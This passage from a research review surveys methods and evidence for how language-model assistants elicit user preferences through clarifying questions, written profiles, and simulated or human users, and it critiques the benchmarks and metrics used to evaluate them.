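A fixed list that is too narrow can also make the training worse. When the list contained only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" received no reward, although it is a good question about animals in general. The resulting model did worse than the untrained one on animals that were not mammals. Even on mammals, it did worse than a model trained on a varied list of the same size. For preferences, the equivalent of the list would be a set of possible users. If everyone in that set liked fiction, the model would learn never to ask whether a user likes fiction.

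Both papers test medical questioning, in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer, but neither tests preferences. ASIG's accuracy barely changed, going from 46.7% to 47.6% with the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% with the larger. AR-BED, retrained on lists of diseases, went from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions not on its lists and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. A fixed GPT-5 model chose the final answers, so these gains come from the questions, but they amount to four more correct cases out of 95 and five more out of 92.

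### A limited number of questions

Rewards for information or success give a model no reason to stop asking unless asking costs something. CollabLLM charges for every token. M R and colleagues put no cost in the reward and limit the number of questions instead. In half of their training runs the simulated user could also run out of patience. With a limit of $B$ questions, the probability that the user answers no more than $b$ of them is

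$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}.$$

If the limit is six questions, the user gives up after the first answer 7% of the time, gives up after three or fewer answers 35% of the time, and answers all six questions 24% of the time. The assistant knows neither the limit nor the user's patience, so it should learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

The assistant trained on impatient users did not clearly learn this. With impatient users and a fixed limit, it recovered 65.9% of the missing details, while the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. When the assistants could also choose to stop, the figures were 57.7% and 61.9%. The patient-trained assistant may have done better because it saw more complete conversations and so had more to learn from.

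The simulated users also differed from real people in when they stopped. Their patience runs out at random, whatever the assistant asks. In the study with 76 people, participants decided when to stop, and they stopped earlier with the better assistant. M R and colleagues suspect that people continue while they feel they still have something important to say. A simulated user could imitate this, because the simulator has the list of details that the assistant has not yet learned.

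With no penalty for length, the trained assistant's questions also grew longer, by 22 to 37 words each in simulation. Limiting the number of questions encourages packing more into each one, and CollabLLM's per-token penalty would discourage that.

### Deciding when to stop

The simplest decision about stopping is whether to ask anything. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to choose between a question and a direct answer, with ties going to the direct answer. With Llama2, it asked a question for 56% of the queries and scored 24.3. Choosing the same share of queries at random gave 23.4, so the learned choice helped only a little. A separate classifier recognised ambiguous queries more accurately (59.0% against 53.7%), but its choices led to a slightly lower score of 23.9. Evidently, a question doesn't always help when a query is ambiguous, since the model may not be able to use the reply.

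Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, study the decision over longer conversations. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden, here what the user wants.) A simulated user starts with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the right product is a toy excavator. The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides for itself when to commit. After each turn, in a separate thread, it ranks 15 candidate products. Its score is

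$$1.5\,\hat r - 0.02\,T,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\hat r$ falls evenly from 1, if the right product is ranked first, to 0 if it is ranked last. Committing after two turns with the right product in fifth place scores 1.03. Committing after eight turns with it in first place scores 1.34, so the six extra turns are worth it. Moving the right product up one place is worth 0.107, slightly more than the cost of five turns.

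Moving the right item from second place to first raises the score as much as moving it from fifteenth to fourteenth, although only the move to first place changes what the user gets. On shopping, GPT-5.4 scored 0.71 and ranked the right product first 12.9% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly lower, at 0.68, but ranked the right product first 32.3% of the time.

Given vague requests, 14 models chose correctly an average of 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. Guessing would be right 7% of the time. The number of turns a model took before choosing hardly depended on the task. GPT-5.4 averaged 1 to 2.5 turns, and Qwen3.5-9B averaged 6 to 8.5. But Qwen3.5-9B was right only 15.8% of the time on shopping, so a longer conversation did not ensure a better choice. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, which may have made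 them choose sooner and less accurately.

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task with a version of this score. Reinforcement learning raised its correct choices from 15.2% to 23.6% and shortened its conversations from 8.9 turns to 7.9. The share of cases where it was confident but wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%. This last change may be the more useful one for deciding when to stop, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer is likely to stop asking questions too soon.

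They also had 50 people play the assistant, with somewhat more specific requests for five products. People found the right product 48% of the time, the best model 37% and the median model about 25%. With so few sessions, the lead over the best model could be chance. Five products is also a small sample given how much success varied between them. Most models nearly always found the dog treats and never found the travel mug.

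The models then read the people's conversations and chose the product themselves. Their median rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's. In STaR-GATE's tests, better questions helped the original model little until it had also learned to use the answers. These newer models could already use the answers, and they had scored lower before because of the conversations they had before choosing.

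## Written summaries of what a user prefers

A system that has learned Reece's taste in books can use it again the next time he asks for one, provided that it keeps what he said in some form. It can store the whole transcript, store numerical beliefs such as OPEN's ten weights, or write a preference profile. (TO-GATE's "summarizer" does none of these, since it only writes the final response.)

Suppose Reece has given three answers. He writes crime noir and loves the classics. He gave up on his last thriller because, as a profiler, he found the killer unconvincing. He wants something short for a train journey on Saturday.

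| What the system keeps | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Transcript | All three answers, in his own words |
| Numerical beliefs | Crime +1.8, classics +1.2, science fiction −0.1 |
| Preference profile | "Enjoys crime noir and classic literature, especially Raymond Chandler. Prefers short books." |

The transcript loses nothing, but it grows with every conversation, and the model has to find the relevant parts each time. The numbers are compact and can include a measure of uncertainty, but a fixed list of features can't include the unconvincing killer. The profile is quick to read and could have mentioned him, but doesn't. It also treats a wish for one train journey as a lasting preference, and it mentions Chandler, although Reece never did.

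### Training a summariser by what its text predicts

It is hard to say in advance what a good profile should contain. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) judge a profile by whether it helps another model predict the user's choices. They present this method, PLUS (preference learning using summarization), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

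PLUS trains two models. The summariser writes a short profile of a user from a few of their past conversations. The reward model uses this profile to score possible responses for that user. As in OPEN, the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the user prefers one response to the other.

The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice. Suppose Reece chose a response recommending a noir novel over one recommending a space opera. The score gaps below are invented.

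| Profile | Score gap in favour of noir | Probability of his choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enjoys crime noir and the classics" | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| "Likes well-written books" | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| "Enjoys science fiction" | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |

The summariser writes the profile without seeing the two responses, so it cannot just say which one the user preferred. The vague profile is true, but it predicts the user's choice no better than chance.

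Training alternates between the two models.

1. The summariser writes profiles for a batch of users.
2. The reward model uses each profile to predict a choice that the user made.
3. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, makes the wording of profiles that led to good predictions more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the same profiles and choices.

The summariser and the reward model each depend on the other to improve. The summariser gets no useful training signal if the reward model's output doesn't depend on the profiles, and the reward model learns to disregard profiles if they are all vague. *RLPF* (2024), an earlier method, trains a summariser with a frozen predictor, an existing language model that predicts the user's future activities from the summary. When Nam and colleagues froze their own reward model and trained only the summariser, accuracy was between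 42% and 54%, about the same as guessing.

In the main experiments, the past conversations showed which response the user chose and which they rejected. Real users seldom see two responses, so Nam and colleagues also tested the summariser without the rejected ones. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.3% on one dataset and did not fall on another. The summariser could probably therefore work from answers to clarifying questions too, though Nam and colleagues did not test this.

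### PLUS with artificial users

Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with five main alternatives. The standard reward model scores responses the same way for everyone. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses each user's past choices into a vector of 512 numbers. The other three are reward models with different inputs: the full past conversations, profiles from an untrained summariser, and a statement of the user's true preferences, which is included to show what a perfect profile might achieve.

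Three of the datasets use artificial users. In Pets, half the users prefer to read about dogs and half about cats. A harder version tests the same models on users who choose between birds and rabbits, which did not appear in training. In the two versions of UltraFeedback, users care about different qualities in a response, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the test includes only pairs on which users disagree. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly using a small reward model of 0.5 billion parameters.

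| What the reward model knows about the user | Pets | Birds and rabbits | UltraFeedback, 2 qualities | UltraFeedback, 4 qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard model) | 44.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
| Vector (VPL) | 100 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| Past conversations in full | 100 | 72.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Profile, untrained summariser | 96.2 | 85.8 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Profile, PLUS | 99.8 | 93.7 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
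| True preferences | 100 | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

Nam and colleagues report relative improvements of 11–77% over the standard model. The largest is on Pets, where a model with no information about the user can do no better than chance, though the accuracies in the table would make that gain 126%. The UltraFeedback results are more informative. PLUS's profiles were as useful as the true preferences when there were two qualities, but with four they closed only about half of the gap between having no information about the user and having the true preferences.

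PLUS uses an extra 3-billion-parameter model to write the profiles, which could give it an unfair advantage over a reward model given the full conversations. But even a 7-billion-parameter reward model given the full conversations reached only 61.8% and 58.8% on the two versions of UltraFeedback.

In Pets, one untrained profile said a user preferred short, factual information, which was no help in choosing between cats and dogs. After training, the summariser wrote that the user was interested in cat behaviour. This helps to explain the results on birds and rabbits, since a summariser that has learned to name the user's favourite animal can do so for new animals, while a vector that has only had to separate cats from dogs is useless for them. However, the result for PLUS on birds and rabbits varied so much over three training runs that its lead over the untrained summariser is uncertain.

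PLUS, which trains its summariser, did better than a stronger summariser not trained for the task. On the version with two qualities, profiles by GPT-4o scored 59.3% with a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained to use them, while PLUS scored 69.9% at that size. With four qualities, the difference was much smaller, at 60.8% against 62.5%.

### PLUS with real people

The results are much weaker on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 of these people and predicted their choices in conversations left out of training. PLUS was right 62.9% of the time and the standard model 59.8%. A variant that allows for disagreement among users but does not tell them apart reached 61.8%. With about 1,000 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so PLUS's lead could be due to chance.

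For 308 people who were not in the training data, PLUS scored 59.7%, below the standard model's 62.9%. The variant that allows for disagreement scored highest, at 65.3%. Nam and colleagues suggest that predicting the majority's choice works well for new users when there is too little data to learn how people differ. Their claim that PLUS is robust with new users therefore rests on the artificial datasets.

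An advantage of text is that a different model can read it. Nam and colleagues gave the profiles to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without training either model further, and asked which of two responses each person had chosen.

| Test cases | GPT-4o alone (%) | With profile (%) | GPT-4.1 alone (%) | With profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, questions about values | 65.7 | 77.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial questions | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
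| New users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

The profiles helped GPT-4o a lot and GPT-4.1 only a little. For new users, they did not help GPT-4.1, which did better without a profile than GPT-4o did with one. Some of GPT-4o's gain may come from general information about what most people like. Several of the published profiles describe someone who wants detailed, balanced, factual answers, which would fit a large share of users. Testing the model with another person's profile, as STaR-GATE did with the wrong persona, would show how much of the gain is personal, but Nam and colleagues report no such test.

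GPT-4o also answered new users' questions with and without the profile, and the answers written with the profile won 72% of the time. The judge was a reward model that was given each person's ratings of how much they valued qualities such as creativity and safety. A model of this kind predicted new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time, slightly worse than the standard model. The ratings may not reveal much, since one person gave the maximum to six of the eight qualities. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer answers written with the profile.

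One of the answers also shows how a profile can mislead the model that reads it. A user whose profile listed autonomy as a value asked about the appeal of owning cats, and GPT-4 replied that the independence of cats might suit the user. Nam and colleagues present this as successful personalisation, but someone who values autonomy in their own life, or in how an assistant treats them, doesn't necessarily value it in a pet. The original conversation might have made clear what kind of autonomy the user meant.

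### Learning to ask by taking a profile apart

PLUS trains a model to write a profile from an existing conversation. Montazeralghaem and colleagues instead start with a finished profile and use it to train a model to ask questions. The idea comes from diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise that has been added to real ones. Their method deletes facts from the profile instead of adding noise.

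Gemini 2.0 first sorts the facts in a profile from general to specific and writes a question for each. The procedure then deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. After each deletion, it pairs the remaining profile with the question that the deleted fact answers. For Lucy, this could produce the following training examples, shown in the order a conversation would use them.

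| Profile so far | Question to learn |
|---|---|
| Empty | "Which genres do you like?" |
| Science fiction | "Which kinds of science fiction?" |
| Science fiction, mostly hard | "What do you look for in the setting?" |
| Science fiction, mostly hard, complex worlds | "Which authors do you admire?" |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write each question from the partial profile paired with it. This requires no simulated conversations to choose between and no score for how well they went. But without them, the procedure never checks whether a question is worth asking, so every fact in the profile gets a question, whether or not that fact would change a recommendation.

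Montazeralghaem and colleagues used profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings. In the tests, the trained model started with an empty profile and asked a simulated user up to ten questions. The researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the original using BLEU and ROUGE, which both measure overlap in wording. Training raised BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49 and ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68.

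These scores come from tests with a simulated user also trained on the generated questions, which may have made it especially good at answering questions of that kind. The trained questioner also did better when the user was a Gemini model without this training, so the simulated user's training cannot fully explain the questioner's advantage. Scores were lower with Gemini, which sometimes failed to find an answer that was in the profile.

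On average, the model asked about genre, era and decade first, then directors, visual style and tone, and finally special effects, humour and atmosphere. This shows that it learned the order in its training data. The study did not compare that order with another in conversations with people, so it may not be the best order for users. Starting with broad questions makes sense when later ones depend on the answers. For example, asking Reece for his favourite hard science fiction author would waste a turn.

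In the same study, the trained model repeated itself less and rebuilt profiles more accurately when the partial profile stored each question with its answer. Answers such as "yes" or "no preference" are useful only if the system also has the question. Storing the questions made the untrained model repeat itself less too, but its results got worse. The researchers attribute this to its new questions being no better than the repeated ones.

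### Does correcting a profile change anything?

People can read a written profile, so in principle they can also edit it. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a survey, lists several reasons to let them, such as correcting errors, removing private details and adding aspirations that their past behaviour does not reveal. For example, Reece could delete Chandler and add that he would like to start reading poetry. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit PLUS's profiles but do not test this.

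Editing a profile only helps if the system responds to the edit. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) proposed a recommender that writes a profile from a person's reviews and predicts their ratings from that profile, which the person can adjust. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt this system and confirmed that it predicts ratings of films and television programmes nearly as well from a short profile as from the full reviews. The average error was 0.784 rating points with the profile and 0.763 with the reviews.

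Then they edited a profile, replacing a liking for romantic comedies with a liking for crime and mystery, and scored 330 titles before and after the change. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 for crime, 0.066 for action and 0.059 for romance, but the differences between genres were not significant. Crime's share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. The model had apparently learned to infer from a profile how generously someone rates, but hardly anything about what they like.

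This also weakens the comparison with full reviews, since a short profile can easily match them if the model barely uses either to tell titles apart. In a further test, the model had to pick out a title the user had liked when it was mixed in with 99 that the user had never reviewed. When given descriptions of the titles, it did no better than chance.

Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective, which rewards accurate ratings instead of correct rankings. They point to a conventional recommender trained to rank, which did much better on the same test. But that recommender has no written profile, so its result doesn't show that a profile-based one trained to rank would respond to edits. PLUS's objective at least avoids this fault, because it depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. A profile that raises both scores equally does not improve it.

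*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which users' edits do have an effect. The system infers interests from what people do on Instagram and Facebook, lists some of them in plain words, and lets users add or remove entries. To avoid making up interests, it drops an inferred interest unless it finds enough supporting events in the person's history. A user's edit needs no such support, and later inferences cannot overrule it.

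In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate, so a list of ten would contain about one mistake. This is more direct evidence than the ratings in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where 20 volunteers from LinkedIn gave generated summaries an average of 4.05 for factual accuracy, presumably out of 5. Neither figure measures what the lists or summaries left out.

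After storing an edit, the system still had to act on it. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with successively more parts removed, and measured the share of newly added interests that led to a matching video later the same day. The share fell by 8.7 percentage points when they removed the extra weight that ranking gives to new interests, by another 11.1 when they also removed the reserved places near the top, and by another 13.7 when they also removed the dedicated search for matching videos. This is good evidence that an edit can change what people see, but the measure doesn't show whether they were happier with it.

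### Agreeing on what a word means

A user can also approve a profile that the system interprets differently. "Likes complex worlds" describes Lucy accurately, but she may mean carefully worked-out physics while the system looks for court intrigue. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) addresses such vague descriptions, using student essays as its example. Its system, AttriFy, has a language model write ten ways of measuring a description and calculates how much they differ. If the measures differ widely, AttriFy asks the user what the description means. Otherwise it writes a small program that scores every essay, and the user can accept, reject or refine it. This measure of vagueness correlated fairly well with people's ratings (0.74 over 50 descriptions).

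But the questions did not clearly help. Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chatbot that had the same program-writing tool, and reported no significant difference in how well they could express what they meant or how much control they had. Further answers made a description vaguer almost as often as they made it clearer, perhaps because people added new conditions as they thought about it. One participant complained of AttriFy's "fundamental absence of taste" after it kept asking how to tell that an essay is good.

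People accepted 88% of AttriFy's programs and 91% of the chatbot's. When Holter and colleagues ran the programs on 200 essays, 63% of them relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a score of zero to more than half of the essays. A zero can be correct if the quality is rare. But the researchers also found accepted programs that did not match what the participant had said they wanted, so acceptance is poor evidence that a definition is right.

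Holter and colleagues suggest letting people inspect the rankings their own definitions produce. Lucy could look at the ten books that score highest for "complex worlds", and if they were all about scheming courtiers, she would know which part of her profile to rewrite.

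## How well the tests measure elicitation

Like a user's acceptance, other measures of success can mislead, because a system can often score well on them without learning much about the user. The table compares five measures from the studies described so far.

| Measure | What it captures | How a system could score well without learning much about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a gold response (STaR-GATE, TO-GATE) | How strongly the conversation points to one target text | Ask about anything the target mentions, relevant or not |
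| Judged win rate (STaR-GATE, TO-GATE) | Whether a judge thinks one system's response suits the user better than another's | Write longer, friendlier or generally better responses |
| Accuracy on a person's held-out choices (GATE, OPEN, PLUS) | Whether the system can predict decisions it has not seen | Predict what most people choose, or ask questions that sway the choices |
| Speed of learning (GATE, OPEN) | How early in the conversation the predictions improve | Learn one broad fact in the first minute and nothing after it |
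| User effort (time, words typed, ratings of difficulty) | What the questions cost the user | Ask nothing |

Held-out choices are probably the hardest measure to fake, because the person supplies the right answers, but they still need a baseline. In GATE's human study, people split about 77–23 on a typical test case, so a predictor that knew only the more popular answer to each case would be right roughly 77% of the time. The judged win rate has an extra weakness, because the judge may favour whichever response comes first, as GPT-4 did in TO-GATE's tests.

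CollabLLM's user study relied on people's own ratings, but clarifying questions can raise satisfaction even when the response contains an error. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of its responses broke an explicit constraint. People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept an error in the part of the decision that the questions had covered.

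### A benchmark with a hidden list of preferences

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (October 2025) scores a response by whether it meets every preference on a hidden list. GPT-4o plays the user, who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn. After each answer, it writes a complete response outside the conversation, which a second copy of GPT-4o judges against the list. The assistant succeeds as soon as a response meets every preference, and fails if none does within ten turns.

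The benchmark has two personalised tasks. In one, the assistant answers questions about medical care, personal finance, pets, shopping or restaurants for travellers, and the user has one to three hidden preferences. In the other, it summarises a news story, an encyclopedia article, a physics paper or a patent for a user with two or three hidden preferences. A third task, Twenty Questions, allows twenty turns. GPT-4o-mini identified 93% of fruits when it knew that the object was a fruit, but only 20% when it did not know the topic.

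The table gives the percentage of successes on the personalised tasks, averaged over topics.

| Assistant | Questions, 1 preference | Questions, 2 | Questions, 3 | Summaries, 2 | Summaries, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85 | 71 | 73 | 84 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85 | 64 | 63 | 80 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 81 | 69 | 61 | 67 | 52 |

These are small models from 2024 or earlier. Each topic in the question task has only ten users, so differences of several points could be due to chance. Success depended more on the topic than on the model. Averaged over the four assistants, it ranged from 98% for medical care with one preference to 32% for shopping with three.

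Success falls as the number of preferences rises. Because a response has to meet all of them at once, this fall doesn't show that the extra preferences are harder to discover. If each preference were as easy to meet as a single one on the same topic, and independent of the others, the assistants would succeed 69% of the time with two preferences and 59% with three. The actual averages were 67% and 62%.

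Judging a response after every turn also gives the assistant up to ten attempts. If a response that ignores a preference has a 10% chance of meeting it by luck, ten independent attempts would succeed 65% of the time. Successive responses resemble each other, so the real effect should be smaller. On medical questions with three hidden preferences, however, Mistral-7B succeeded 93% of the time, and its successful conversations took fewer than two questions on average, which looks suspiciously fast. One answer can reveal several preferences, but some of these responses probably met preferences that the assistant had never asked about. Results for responses written before any questions would show how often this happens, but the researchers don't report them.

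The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. Three Claude models reviewed its work and decided by majority vote that it had followed its instructions in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for Mistral-7B. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is a suitable judge, but by this measure it departed from its instructions in about a quarter of conversations. Individual verdicts may be more reliable, since each conversation contains about five.

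Another problem is that the simulated user, played by GPT-4o, can make up preferences that don't count towards the score. In one published example, a user asks for restaurants in Mumbai, and the only preference on the hidden list is avoiding spicy food. In reply to questions, the simulated user told GPT-4o-mini that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food, told Qwen that it was curious about dishes from Maharashtra, and told Mistral that it wanted butter chicken and biryani. An assistant could recommend a mild Italian restaurant to someone who had just asked for Maharashtrian food and still succeed. Montazeralghaem and colleagues avoid this by instructing their simulated user to reply "I don't know" if the profile has no answer.

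The researchers also tested the summaries with a more active user, who could comment on a draft instead of answering the question. For the two assistants they tested, average success rose from 73% to 95%, with no change in the average number of turns. The researchers consider such users unrealistic, because people rarely stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well. Still, objecting to a draft can be easier than describing the ideal summary in advance, so showing a draft may sometimes reveal more than asking another question.

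In the question task, the most common errors were neglecting a preference the assistant had already discovered and meeting it only partly. The success rate therefore depends on both how well the assistant asks questions and how well it uses the answers, as does STaR-GATE's win rate.

### Simulated users compared with people

Cost is one of the main reasons for simulating users. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report in *SimulatorArena* that a maths-tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and at most $0.09 with a simulated user. They had 107 people work with nine assistants on maths problems or documents, and compared the resulting 909 conversations with simulated versions.

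Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers on 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A total of 451 people and 31 language models played the customers, with three people per task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

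The table shows how GPT-4o differed from people when it played the user in the two studies.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a detailed user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service: short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% | – |
| Customer service: polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% | – |
| Customer service: messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | – |
| Maths tutoring: words per message | 15.5 | 89.5 | 23.5 |
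| Documents: words per message | 32.6 | 123.9 | 58.2 |

Long, cooperative answers make broad questions look better than they are. "Tell me about yourself" works well if Reece replies with 90 well-chosen words, but poorly if he types "I'm a writer". Long answers can also hide the difference between two systems, since a user who volunteers everything makes up for bad questions. A simulated user that reveals only what the assistant asks about, like the one in the latent-preference benchmark, probably exaggerates the difference.

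The people in the τ-bench study were also acting out written instructions, so the study compares people and models playing the same role. People with needs of their own may differ from the models even more.

Better personas can help. Dou, Galley and colleagues gave their simulators profiles that described how a person writes and interacts, and in some versions what they knew or wanted. This raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A profile of the person's interaction style worked best for maths. STaR-GATE's personas describe a user's life and interests, but to be realistic, Reece might also need to be terse or impatient. However, Dou and colleagues extracted their profiles from the conversations they then tried to reproduce, and a developer who invents users has no such conversations to draw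 on.

Making a simulator more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in others. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to imitate the human behaviour they had observed, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test, although some of its habits became more human. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

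The errors also depend on the task and the user, so no single correction would fix them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Results with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

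A method that does better in simulation may show no clear advantage with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two ways of learning a writing style from a user's edits. One showed the model earlier edits, and the other kept a written list of inferred preferences, much like a preference profile. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a system without personalisation after a single edit. Among the 30 human participants left after exclusions, only the group using the written list saw a significant improvement between the first summary and the last. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to credit the method for this, because the eight people in that group showed signs of fatigue and seemed to be just cutting sentences.

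A simulator can also sound like a person without deciding like one, a distinction that *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes for sales conversations. Suppose half of users are patient and give up after a fourth question 10% of the time, while the other half are impatient and give up 50% of the time. A simulator that gives up 30% of the time, whichever type of user it is playing, matches the overall rate. But training on it would give a system no incentive to treat impatient users differently.

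Some newer tests simulate a wider variety of users. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying software requirements, bases its simulated users on types found in real conversations between developers and coding agents, including a vague requester, an expert who picks at details and a user who changes their mind. The last type is particularly relevant to preferences because some methods, such as BED-LLM, discard any hypothesis that contradicts an earlier answer.

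### Rating the questions themselves

Researchers can also rate questions without looking at what the conversation achieves. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for ambiguous web searches. A language model writes several clarifying questions for each search and filters out weak ones, and a simulated user answers the rest. Three GPT-4o judges, one prompted to be strict, one typical and one lenient, score each question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including clarity, specificity and usefulness.

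The three judges usually agreed closely, but they are versions of one model and may make the same mistakes, so a comparison with people is more informative. Thirty crowdworkers ranked questions from five sources, with 200 questions from each. The workers and the GPT-4o judges agreed on the top source, a version of GPT-4 that wrote questions at several levels of randomness, and both put human-written questions last.

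But highly rated questions improved the searches much less than expected from their ratings. The winning questions averaged 8.4 for usefulness, compared with about 4.6 for questions from a plainly prompted model. Siro and colleagues added each question and its simulated answer to the search and measured how well four systems ranked the results, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Search system | Plainly prompted questions | Highest-rated questions |
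|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.276 | 0.298 |
| BERT | 0.462 | 0.498 |
| T5 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Llama | 0.693 | 0.704 |

The judges' overall scores also hardly reflected the burden on the user. They correlated strongly with usefulness (0.90) but barely with complexity (0.08), which covers unnecessary jargon and assumptions. The winning questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 9.7 for people's questions.

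The same experiments show that a simulated answer can look realistic but be less informative than a human one. Crowdworkers rated simulated answers about as highly as human ones, preferring the simulated answer in 41.8% of pairs and the human one in 39.9%. Yet all four search systems ranked results better with the human answers, although these were shorter. The differences were small, between 0.007 and 0.027 on the same scale.

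Ratings like these could help remove confusing or irrelevant questions before a test with users. They can't replace the test, because a question's value depends partly on the person answering. "Which authors do you like?" looks useful but achieves nothing if the user can't name any.

### Does the preference exist before the question?

The latent-preference benchmark gives its user fixed preferences, and STaR-GATE and TO-GATE write each gold response from a fixed persona. Psychologists have long doubted that people's preferences are fixed. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a larger prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. People with a settled preference should have favoured the same bet both times. Slovic and others argued that people often construct their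 preferences while answering, partly from how the question is asked.

If that happens in elicitation, the system helps create the preferences it then measures. Reece may have no view on the length of a novel until an assistant asks whether he wants something short. If he says yes and then picks the shorter of two books in a test, the system will have predicted his choice correctly but may also have caused it. Drafts can have a similar effect. Gröner and Chiou discuss the criticism that people who edit a ready-made summary anchor on its style and settle for something acceptable, when they might have written something quite different themselves.

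However, a question can also remind people of something they already care about. A traveller who has avoided spicy food for years may forget to mention it when asking about restaurants, and an assistant that didn't ask about it would serve her worse. Both explanations predict that the question will change what she chooses, so a change in her choices can't show which one is right.

An experiment could separate them by varying the wording. Suppose readers are randomly assigned to answer either "Do you prefer short novels?" or "Do you prefer long novels?", and all of them later choose between short and long books. If the questions only remind people of an existing preference, both groups should choose short books about equally often. If those asked about short novels choose short books 60% of the time and the others 40%, the wording has shaped some of the choices. Repeating the choice a week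 later would show whether the effect lasts, and asking people about the book after they finish it would show whether the preference served them well.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of elicitation would change only how the system chooses its questions. The same language model would write every final response from the transcript, every system would ask the same number of questions, and users would be assigned to systems at random without knowing which one they had. The test would also need baselines. The following example, with invented scores from 0 to 100, shows how they might separate the sources of a gain.

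| Condition | Invented score |
|---|---|
| No questions, generic response | 50 |
| No questions, response based on what most people like | 58 |
| Three fixed questions, the same for everyone | 66 |
| Three questions from a prompted model | 68 |
| Three questions from a trained model | 71 |

The trained model beats the generic response by 21 points, but 8 of these come from knowing what people usually like and another 8 from asking any sensible questions. Letting a prompted model adapt the questions to the user adds 2 points, and training adds 3. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 21 points to the trained model.

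Matching the number of questions isn't enough to equalise users' effort, since a system can pack several into one turn, as the trained assistant did in STaR-GATE's example. The researchers should also report how many words people typed and how long they took. People should bring their own requests and judge the responses themselves, preferably after checking them carefully, given what Zheng and colleagues found.

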